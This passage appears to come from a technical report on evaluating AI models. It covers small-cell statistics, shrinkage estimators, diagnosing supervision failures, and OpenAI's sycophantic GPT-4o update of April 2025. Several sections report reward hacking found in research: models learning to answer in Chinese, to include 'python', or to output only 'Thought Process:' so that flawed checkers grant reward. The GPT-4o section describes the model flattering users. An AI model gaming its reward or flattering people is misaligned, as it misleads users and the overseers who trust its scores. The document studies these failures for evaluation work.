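The paper proposes letting users set the weights. Its interface shows the categories as a tree, and users select the relevant ones, adjust their weights and see the ranking change. A team building a tutoring app, for example, could leave out software development and give extra weight to explanations for a particular audience. Users can also open a category and read its prompts, which helps because a name like "simple queries" is vague. The evidence that this leads to better choices is limited, since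 the evaluation was a qualitative study with ten participants.

User-set weights have drawbacks. If every company uses its own, they no longer share a common ranking to compare against. A user who can see the ranking while adjusting the weights may also, even unintentionally, keep adjusting until a favourite comes first. Users can prevent this by setting the weights before they look at the scores, ideally based on a sample of their own prompts. Heavy weight on a narrow category also makes the ranking noisier, because fewer votes decide it.

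The user also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. The paper's hierarchy has 8 top-level categories, 53 mid-level ones and 400 fine ones. The researchers chose 400 because more clusters would have been more specific but left too few votes in each to tell models apart. They then moved 13% of the clusters by hand. To see how much these choices mattered, they repeated the procedure with different numbers of clusters and checked which prompts fell into categories with unusual rankings. The results agreed for 86% of the prompts, so the main patterns seem fairly robust.

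Reweighting categories can't correct errors in the scores within a category. If voters prefer an elegant wrong answer to a plain right one in mathematics, giving mathematics more weight also gives their mistakes more weight. A user who cares about correctness would need a different grader for that category.

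## Estimating results when cells are small

Narrow categories contain few results, and splitting them by several labels at once leaves far fewer in each cell. Crossing the labels is still worthwhile because a fault can be limited to one group of raters on one kind of task. Suppose a test has 12 rater subgroups and 10 task categories, with the same number of results in each of the 120 cells. Raters accept 90% of a model's answers in every cell except one, where raters over 65 accept only 50% of its medical answers. The overall score is 89.7%. A split by subgroup gives 86% for raters over 65, and a split by task gives 86.7% for medicine. Both drops are easy to overlook, even though acceptance in the affected cell is 40 points lower than in the others.

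If the evaluator also separates five supervision types, there are 5 × 12 × 10 = 600 cells, and 3,000 ratings leave an average of five in each. Real data are not spread evenly across cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Of the women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave out groups this small or merge them into "other", so they can't find a fault that affects only one of them.

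### Margins of error

For pass-or-fail results, a score p from n independent cases has

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. At 90% accuracy:

| Cases in the cell | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 26.3 |

The interval in the last row reaches 116%, which is impossible. The formula also gives a margin of zero when a model passes every case, even if there are only five cases. Both faults come from treating the error as normally distributed, which works only in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models with a preset true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often.

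They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model passes 23 of 25 cases, the ordinary formula gives an interval of 81% to 103%, while the Wilson interval is 75% to 98%. For five passes out of five, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%. Cells this small occur in well-known benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, which then had about 300 research-level mathematics problems, had 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

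### Ratings that share an item or a rater

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. But ten ratings by one strict person mostly measure that person's strictness, and ten ratings of one bad answer mostly measure that answer. If ratings come in clusters of m, and two ratings from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings are worth only

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 50 people give 20 ratings each, and the correlation between ratings from the same person, ρ, is 0.2. Their 1,000 ratings carry as much information as 208 independent ones, and the margin of error at 90% accuracy grows from 1.9 to 4.1 percentage points.

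Real clusters vary in size, and nobody knows the correlation in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect from the data. The evaluator subtracts the average score from every result, multiplies the remainders for each pair of results in the same cluster, and adds up the products, counting each pair in both orders. Then

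clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + sum of products / n²)

When results in a cluster tend to be good or bad together, the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05 times as large for an Anthropic model, so the estimate was only about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each asked in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

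The correction handles one kind of cluster at a time, but ratings can share both an item and a rater. A multilevel model with terms for item and rater, like the one Homan and colleagues fitted to DICES, accounts for both. The correction also needs many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were still too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

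Ignoring clusters can make a crossed effect seem established when the evidence for it is weak. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets. They tested whether any combination of race and gender had an extra effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects. When they treated every snippet as independent, they found clear evidence of an extra effect (p < 0.001). But only 105 people had recorded the snippets. When they averaged the results for each speaker first, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but the evidence for an extra effect disappeared. They note that such an effect could still exist, since 105 speakers may be too few to detect it.

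### False alarms and the worst cell

An evaluator who tests 600 cells at the 5% level will get about 30 significant results even if no cell differs from the rest. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but a cell of 25 cases would then have to score roughly 24 points below an average of 90% to count as significant.

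False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the share of false alarms among the flagged cells. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Calculate a p-value for each cell and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the share q of false alarms to tolerate, such as 10%.
3. Compare the p-value in position k with q × k / 600.
4. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its limit, and flag that cell and every cell before it.

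To flag 12 cells with q = 10%, for example, the twelfth-smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.1 × 12 / 600 = 0.002. On average, no more than 10% of the flagged cells will be false alarms. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but it may fail when cells share raters or items. The procedure is therefore worth checking on shuffled data, as Xu and Wu did for changes between model versions.

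Software can also rank cells for closer inspection. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups, shows the groups that rank highest on a combination of p-value and size of gap. This is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but as in the search for weak task categories, cells whose scores are low by chance are more likely to top the list. Even when cells really do differ, the one with the lowest score is usually both worse than average and underestimated by chance.

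### Shrinking cell scores towards the average

Shrinkage corrects for this luck by moving each cell's score part of the way towards the overall mean:

estimate = w × cell mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

The best weight w depends on two variances. Let B be the between-cell variance, which measures how much the true cell scores differ from each other, and let V be the cell's sampling variance, which is the within-cell variance divided by the number of cases. With weight w, the sampling error contributes w²V to the expected squared error. The pull towards the overall mean contributes (1 − w)²B, because true scores typically differ from that mean by √B. The total,

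w²V + (1 − w)²B

is smallest when wV = (1 − w)B, which gives

w = B / (B + V)

Take a cell with 25 cases and a mean of 70%, where the overall mean is 90%. If the between-cell standard deviation is 5 points and the within-cell one is 30, then B = 25 and V = 900 / 25 = 36. The weight is 25 / 61, or about 0.41, and the estimate is 0.41 × 70 + 0.59 × 90, or about 82%. Across cells of this size, the typical error is 3.8 points, compared with 6 for using the cell means unchanged and 5 for giving every cell the overall mean. The weight grows with the number of cases:

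| Cases in the cell | Weight w | Estimate for a cell mean of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 87.6% |
| 25 | 0.41 | 81.8% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 75.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 70.7% |

The evaluator has to estimate the between-cell variance, B, from the data. The observed cell means vary both because the cells differ and because of sampling, so the evaluator subtracts the expected sampling variance from the variance of the means. If the means have a variance of 61 and the sampling variance is 36, B is 25. The evaluator should estimate the within-cell variance from all the cells pooled together. A cell that passed five cases out of five has an observed variance of zero, so using its own variance would give it a weight of 1, although it is one of the least reliable cells.

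Raj's correction for individual raters in *PEBS* uses the same principle. Medical researchers also use shrinkage to compare a drug's effect between groups of patients. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulatory guidance proposes it, and evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials suggests it can predict results better than standard estimates.

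### Using what related cells have in common

Simple shrinkage pulls every cell's estimate towards the same overall mean, even when cells that share a label would give a better target. If a model does badly with all older raters, the estimate for a small cell of older raters should move towards the average for older raters. The structured regression method of Herlihy and colleagues does this by predicting each cell's score from its labels. The prediction includes a term for each label, such as an age group, and one for each cell. It can also include other facts about the cases, such as how often the patients had been in hospital.

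The regression has a separate term for every cell, so without a penalty it would return the raw cell means. To prevent this, the fitting procedure, called the lasso, adds a penalty proportional to the size of the terms. A very large penalty would give every cell the same average. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest, sets the penalty between these extremes. Larger cells count for more in the fit.

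To test structured regression, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population, drew 20 samples of 5,000, and estimated six performance measures for the 32 groups. Structured regression and two simpler forms of shrinkage had substantially lower errors than the raw group means, and the improvement was largest for groups of 25 or fewer. The reductions are shown in charts, without an overall percentage. The three methods performed about equally well, with structured regression usually slightly ahead on small groups. It also provides confidence intervals, which in this test were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

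SureMap, by an overlapping team, splits each cell's score into additive parts. For cells defined by sex and age, the model is

true score = shared effect + sex effect + age effect + effect of this particular cell

Each kind of effect has its own variance, which determines how strongly the method shrinks it. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) chooses these variances with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of the smoothed scores without held-out data. The formula adds the squared distance between the smoothed and raw scores to a penalty for following the raw scores too closely.

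SureMap beat the other methods on the hospital data and on a census task in which Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes. On a speech recognition task it did about as well as a simpler shrinkage method. The largest gains were again in small groups.

A second version lets several organizations that use the same model share information. Each supplies only its group means and counts, which is easier to agree to than sharing the data. Khodak and colleagues tested this version on an income classifier trained in California and used in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, it halved the typical error of the raw means and improved the estimates for 48 of the 50. On speech recordings grouped into 20 sets, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. The method is useful even with figures from just one other organization.

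Most of SureMap's advantage came from the shared effect and the effects of single attributes. Terms for pairs of attributes didn't help, which suggests that performance gaps in these datasets were mostly additive. A language model with a fault confined to one subgroup on one task would not fit that pattern. The tests also left out the rarest groups, those with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, because nobody could know their true scores.

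A more recent method adds the scores of a cheap grader. If a language model judge has scored every output in a cell and people have graded a random sample, then

estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample

If the judge's average is 84% and people score the sample 6 points lower than the judge does, the estimate is 78%. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) first adjust the weight given to the judge's scores, so that an uninformative judge has almost no influence. They then shrink the results across cells, optionally following a hierarchy so that the estimate for a narrow task draws most on other tasks in its category. They tested the method on a benchmark and on conversations from a deployed system, where every true score was known. The method gave more accurate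 estimates than the same calculations without shrinkage, and its intervals had close to the intended coverage.

### When shrinkage hides a bad cell

All these methods can make a truly bad cell look acceptable. Suppose the true score of the cell in the worked example is 60%. With a weight of 0.41, its estimate would average about 78%, and the typical error would be 18 points, compared with 6 for the raw mean. For cells of this size, shrinkage reduces the expected error only if the true score is within about 9 points of the overall mean. If the true scores follow a bell curve, about 94% of cells are within that range, but the other 6% include the bad cells that the evaluator is looking for.

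Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards showing less disparity and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports the same problem in simulated school assessments, where heavy pooling increased the error for very small groups that differed from the groups they were pooled with.

The best response is to publish the raw score, the shrunken estimate, the number of cases and an interval for every important cell, and to collect more data where the two scores differ. In the example, the gap between the raw score of 70% and the shrunken estimate of 82% is a good reason to test another 200 cases. If the cell's mean is still 70% after 225 cases, the weight on that mean rises to 0.86 and the estimate falls to about 73%. If the low score was bad luck, the mean will rise.

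The choice of score in the meantime depends on how serious a mistake would be. For ranking dozens of cells, the shrunken estimates are better on average. When a cell has to meet a safety minimum, a developer should not rely on other cells' good performance to show that it does. The raw score and its interval are safer, even if they show only that the cell needs more testing.

### How many cases to collect

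Before the test, an evaluator can choose an acceptable margin of error M and solve the standard error formula for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / M²

At 90% accuracy, a margin of error of 5 points requires 139 independent cases, and a margin of 3 points requires 385. Achieving a 5-point margin in all 600 cells would require about 83,000 cases, so most evaluators will have to choose a few cells in advance and estimate the rest with shrinkage. Clustered ratings multiply the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor that reduces the effective n.

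Comparing two models requires a different calculation. If both models answer the same items, differences in item difficulty partly cancel. Miller gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of D, with a 5% false alarm rate, as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item-by-item differences / D²

With a plausible variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, and detecting a 10-point difference within one stratum takes 88. These counts apply when a model's score on an item doesn't change between trials. When it does change, running more trials per item can lower the smallest detectable difference. In Miller's example with 198 items, going from one trial per item to ten lowers it from 13.2 points to 7.5, but no number of trials could bring it below about 6.6 without more items.

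A sample drawn in proportion to actual use contains too few cases from rare strata. In a sample of 3,000, a stratum with 3% of the traffic would have 90 cases, which gives a margin of error of 6.2 points if accuracy is 90%. The evaluator can draw more cases from that stratum and give each one less weight in the overall score. This works only if the draws are random and the evaluator knows each case's chance of selection.

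Conversations that users complained about are not a random sample, and collecting more of them doesn't fix the bias. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with the PRISM ratings. They drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias stayed about the same, but the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true score far less than 95% of the time.

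### Releasing item-level results

Outsiders can check or repeat a split only if they have the individual results. Suppose a developer reports 80% for each of two rater groups and 80% for each of two tasks, with equal numbers in every cell. These averages would be the same if all four cells were at 80%, or if one group was at 100% on the first task and 60% on the second while the other group was the reverse. Clustered standard errors and item-by-item comparisons of two models also require individual results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, therefore takes a table of items as its input instead of a pair of scores.

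In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should publish such tables routinely. Their example is MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on which average scores have kept rising. Readers can't tell from the averages whether models have become more capable, the questions have become too easy, or the answers have leaked into the training data. With results for each item, evaluators can investigate these explanations and decide which items to replace. The researchers have started a public repository, OpenEval, for such data.

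A developer has reasons to withhold some of the data. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a record of one person's ratings, age, ethnicity and country could identify that person. The developer can reduce the first risk by releasing scores with item codes and category labels but without the questions. Readers can then recalculate most of the statistics, but they cannot find a category that nobody has labelled. To reduce the second risk, the developer can give raters random codes and group their ages broadly, or let outside researchers analyse the full records under an agreement. Each rater needs the same code throughout the file so that readers can tell which ratings came from the same person.

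## When a weak stratum shows that supervision failed

With enough results, an evaluator can be confident that a stratum scores low, but the score alone doesn't show why. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes an imaginary classifier that is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on one small subgroup, even when retrained with other random seeds. The subgroup's labels might be noisier, its cases might differ from those in training, an unrecorded factor might matter, or the model might blur distinctions that this subgroup depends on. Even noisy labels would count as a supervision failure only if they were in the training data, because noisy test labels would make a good model score poorly.

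A developer who wants to conclude that supervision failed has to establish five premises, each of which rules out a rival explanation:

| Premise | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The stratum scores lower than a fair comparison | Its cases differ from those in other strata | Compare it with similar cases elsewhere |
| The gap is not noise | Chance, or a search through many strata | Calculate an interval and retest on fresh items |
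| The test labels there are valid | A faulty answer key or grader | Have experts relabel a sample, then rescore the same outputs |
| Difficulty or missing capability doesn't explain the gap | The model could not do these tasks under any supervision | Try better prompts and many attempts per item |
| Changing the supervision alone removes the gap | Something else changed too, such as the amount of training | Retrain matched models that differ only in the signal |

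The checks for noise are the same as for any small cell. The other four need more explanation.

### Gaps between groups without a fault

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a gap between subgroups is unreliable evidence of a fault, because even the best possible model usually performs differently on populations that differ.

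Suppose a model predicts whether patients will have a complication. Some patients are clear cases with a 10% risk, so predicting "no complication" is right 90% of the time. Others are unclear cases with a 40% risk, so the same prediction is right only 60% of the time, and no better prediction is possible from the information available. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B are clear cases, the accuracies are

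group A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%

group B: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%

The model treats similar patients identically and makes the best possible prediction for each, yet the gap is 15 points. A chatbot could show a similar gap if its older users ask about more complicated illnesses.

Pfohl and colleagues propose controlling for such differences by reweighting. The evaluator takes the whole population and weights each case by the probability that a case with its characteristics belongs to the subgroup. With 1,000 patients in each group, 300 of the 1,100 clear cases belong to B, so each clear case gets a weight of 300/1,100. Each unclear case gets 700/900. The weights then add up to 300 for clear cases and 700 for unclear ones, which is B's own mix. The test statistic is

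T = subgroup's score − reweighted population's score

Here both scores are 69%, so T is zero and the mix of cases explains the whole gap. If T were clearly below zero, the evaluator would need another explanation.

Which characteristic to control for depends on how the groups differ. If patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups, the evaluator can control for symptoms. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and patients with the disease look alike in both, controlling for the outcome works, provided that the model doesn't use group membership. If the same symptoms imply different risks in the two groups, neither control is enough. Differences in predicted risk can still explain the gap, but only for a model that makes the best possible predictions for each group. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the control based on how the data arose.

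They tried the method on US census data, split by race and ethnicity. People's other characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between groups when the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. On the insurance task, telling the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, apparently because the same characteristics were related to coverage differently in different groups.

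The reweighted comparison can also hide a supervision failure. Suppose poor training labels lower the model's accuracy on unclear cases from 60% to 50% in both groups. Overall accuracy then falls to 82% for group A and 62% for group B. The reweighted population also scores 62%, so T is still zero, although better labels would raise B's accuracy by 7 points and A's by only 2. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate errors due to a poorly fitted model from errors that even the best model would make. It can also fail when the data don't represent the intended population, unless the evaluator knows how the data were selected.

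### Wrong test labels and missing capability

Faulty test items and unsuitable graders can create or hide a gap, as the audits of coding benchmarks and METR's comparison with maintainers showed. MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark, suggests how large the effect can be. It asks models to calculate risk scores from patient notes, and its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts for the answer key. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a newer model recalculate each answer without seeing the original. They estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or ask for a score that the notes don't support. On 50 of the most disputed cases, physicians agreed with 74% of the new labels and 20% of the old ones.

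Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels. Ye and colleagues say these scores understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Anyone who trusted the old scores could have blamed the models' medical training for what were actually errors in the answer key. The corrected scores may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because most of the new labels also come from a language model and could share some of its mistakes.

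Sometimes the check rules out the labels as the cause. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. Its first labels came from conference results, which might reflect how the experiments turned out, and a model judging only the proposal can't know that. So the researchers scored the same predictions on 327 proposals against experts' judgements of the proposals alone. With ordinary prompts, the models approved proposals too readily under both sets of labels, so the choice of labels doesn't explain that tendency.

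A low score on valid items can still mean that the model lacks the capability. An easy first check is to have the model attempt each problem many times. A model that solves a problem in 3% of attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100. It would usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but training could plausibly make the successful approach more common. This check requires answers that are hard to guess, since 100 guesses at a multiple-choice question will almost certainly include the right one.

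A model that succeeds at a task has the capability to do it, but a model that fails may have it too. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach. But the paper's own training method raised the share of new competition problems that a model solved even when given many attempts, which suggests that training can sometimes help a model reach answers it couldn't reach before.

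Researchers can also bring out hidden capabilities with prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which is called elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that elicitation has no clear stopping point, because some further improvement is always possible. A matched model trained on correct labels, like the strong ceiling in the weak-to-strong experiments, is a more useful reference point, because if it does well, the task was learnable.

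### Retraining with only the labels changed

Suppose a model scores 85% on short proofs and 60% on long ones. Its training labels came from crowd workers, who marked each proof as valid or invalid after a quick look. The developer suspects that the workers missed errors in the middle of long proofs, so it collects 500 new long proofs and has both the crowd workers and expert mathematicians label them. It then trains two more models that differ only in whether the labels for those 500 proofs come from the crowd workers or the experts. Other mathematicians grade the test.

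| Training data | Score on long proofs |
|---|---|
| Original data | 60% |
| Original data plus 500 proofs with the old kind of label | 61% |
| Original data plus the same 500 proofs with expert labels | 80% |

The total gain is 20 points. More data of the same quality accounts for 61 − 60 = 1 point, and better labels account for 80 − 61 = 19. With 200 independent proofs in the test, the 95% margin on the 19-point difference is about 9 points, so chance in the choice of proofs is unlikely to explain it. The developer should still repeat the training with other random seeds.

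The conclusion depends on the second row of the table. If the developer had trained only the model with expert labels, it couldn't have told whether the labels or the extra proofs caused the improvement. If the old kind of label had also given 79%, the problem would have been that the original data contained too few long proofs, and hiring experts would be a waste of money. If both models had scored about 61%, the labels would still be a possible cause of the low score, because 500 corrections might be too few to outweigh the original data.

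Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 medical calculations. The only difference was whether the old or new labels determined the reward. Both copies scored 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases before training. Late in training, the copy with the old labels averaged 38.4% and the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9%.

On the full set of 887 test cases with new labels, the scores were 62.6% and 71.4%. The gap was smaller there because the old and new labels agreed on most of the cases, whereas the 50 physician-labelled cases came from those with the most disagreement. One would expect this if the labels caused the difference. The 887 cases are weaker evidence in one respect, because their labels came from the same procedure that produced the better model's training labels, while the physicians worked out their answers independently. The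 published interval for the 13.5-point gap, 10.6 to 16.6, looks too narrow for a test of 50 cases. It seems to cover variation between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) but not variation from the choice of cases.

A comparison arm is especially important in reinforcement learning, because even meaningless rewards can raise a score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically checked rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. A developer who measured only the second gain would attribute all of it to the correct answers, although random rewards produced a gain nearly three quarters as large.

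The effect varies between models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for a Llama model or made it worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Another explanation is that training makes existing abilities easier to use. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training questions were strings of random tokens. Accuracy rose only when the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include a random-reward baseline and results from more than one family of models.

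### Four failures and the pattern each leaves

Retraining can show that the supervision was at fault, but the remedy depends on what was wrong with it.

| Failure | Typical pattern | Effect of more data of the same kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | Low scores on tasks with few or no useful training examples | Helps if it covers those tasks | Any sound labels for those tasks |
| Wrong labels | The model agrees with its training labels but not with experts | Little gain, or further harm | Corrected labels |
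| Proxy rewarded in place of the goal | The training reward rises while a trusted score stalls or falls | Often widens the gap | A different measure of success |
| Disagreement averaged away | High agreement with the majority, low agreement with one consistent group | Moves the model closer to the majority | Separate answers, or an openly chosen policy |

A signal can be missing even when the training data include plenty of examples. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. If every answer fails, they all have the average reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer could train on thousands of long proofs this way and provide almost no signal about them. A quick way to detect this problem is to measure the share of questions with both successes and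 failures. Checkers can also remove the signal by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

The kind of label error usually matters more than the number of errors. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Wrong answers that the model was inclined to give were more harmful. They lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. But some models are much more fragile. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when random errors affected 30% of questions.

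If a model can learn to trigger errors in its supervision, it can earn reward without answering correctly. In a controlled arithmetic task, training with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. In another study, a language model judge tended to approve any answer that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The reward is high in such cases, so developers need a separate trusted score on a sample of outputs throughout training.

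Supervision can reward a proxy for quality even when every judgement is accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which a strong judge scored answers against a rubric. Other judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Better judging would not have helped, because the rubric left out or misrepresented what made an answer good.

When labels are averaged, disagreement between annotators is easy to mistake for wrong labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) explains that methods for finding label errors usually assume one correct label per item, whereas differences between annotators often reflect real uncertainty. A developer who cleaned a dataset with such a method could delete the labels of a group that consistently disagrees with the others. Repeated labels and retraining both help to distinguish disagreement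 from error. After retraining, correcting an error should raise accuracy for every group that labels carefully, while adopting one group's label on a disputed item lowers accuracy for the other group.

### Planted faults

Researchers can test whether a low stratum points to the right cause by creating a fault deliberately. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, did this with a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. Its test suite has 238 checks in 23 slices, each slice covering one part of the software, although four slices are empty. The checks run without a language model, so the results don't vary between runs. The researchers disabled or degraded one part at a time and recorded the drop in the pass rate, in percentage points:

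| Degraded part | Whole suite | That part's own slice | Rank of that slice among 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for off-topic requests | 1.7 | 36.4 | 1 |
| Detection of the user's intent | 4.2 | 25.0 | 2 |
| Decision to escalate a request | 4.6 | 50.0 | 1 |
| Scan for attacks | 5.0 | 63.2 | 1 |
| Rewording of requests | 5.9 | 80.0 | 1 |
| Division of requests into steps | 5.9 | 90.9 | 1 |
| Matching of words to catalogue entries | 26.5 | 95.2 | 2 |

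The affected part's own slice fell furthest in five of the seven cases and second furthest in the other two. In those two, the affected part supplies information to other parts, and a small slice that depended on it fell further. The overall rate dropped only a little because it averages the affected slices with the rest.

Zhang and colleagues point out that some of this success was inevitable, since they wrote each slice to test one part. They recreated two faults from the agent's real history. Neither changed any slice, because no check covered the behaviour. In another real failure, the agent didn't place about half of the orders customers had confirmed, and the slice for that behaviour was one of the four empty ones.

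The experiment tests software components, not training signals. Breaking the attack scan doesn't change the code of the other components, but a wrong training label changes a network that handles every task. Experiments with medical images show how far the damage can spread.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment that relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, retrained a disease classifier, and tested it on correct labels. Repeating this for 11 combinations of dataset and group showed that the damage depended on whether a model could tell from an image which group the patient belonged to. The reason is that a model's prediction is a weighted average over the groups:

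P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

Suppose the affected group supplies 30% of the images. For images that clearly show the disease, a model that can recognise the group learns a probability of 0.75 for that group and 1 for the others. A model that can't recognise it learns 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.925 for everyone. With a decision threshold of 0.8, the model that recognises the group would miss every such case in it, and the other model would miss none. In the experiments, accuracy fell significantly only where the groups were easy to recognise, and mostly in the group with the wrong labels.

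Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found a similar pattern with a model that classified mammograms by breast density. They mislabelled some of the dense cases from one scanner manufacturer. When the errors were in the Fujifilm images, which were 2.7% of the data and easy to recognise, the share of dense Fujifilm cases the model detected fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. Detection for the other manufacturers fell by less than one percentage point.

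They then planted the same errors in a random third of the images, which the model couldn't distinguish from the rest, and detection hardly changed. But developers also use labelled data to choose a model's decision threshold. When those labels contained the same errors, detection fell by about 9 points in all three thirds, including the two with correct labels. A stratum with good labels can therefore score low because of errors elsewhere, and bad labels may not lower a stratum's score if correct examples from other strata compensate.

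### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company changed and how its tests missed the problem.

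The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

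The A/B results were weak evidence because one of the measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal used in training. A small test of whether the model corrected mistaken beliefs in users' questions could have revealed the problem.

OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said more simply that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. Restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which changes, because it reversed them all at once.

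Later research makes the explanation more plausible. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a reward that favours agreement changes a model's behaviour. If the model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, and optimization is weak, then

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

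where β is the strength of optimization. With p = 0.4, β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, agreement rises by about 6 percentage points. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief barely changes, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

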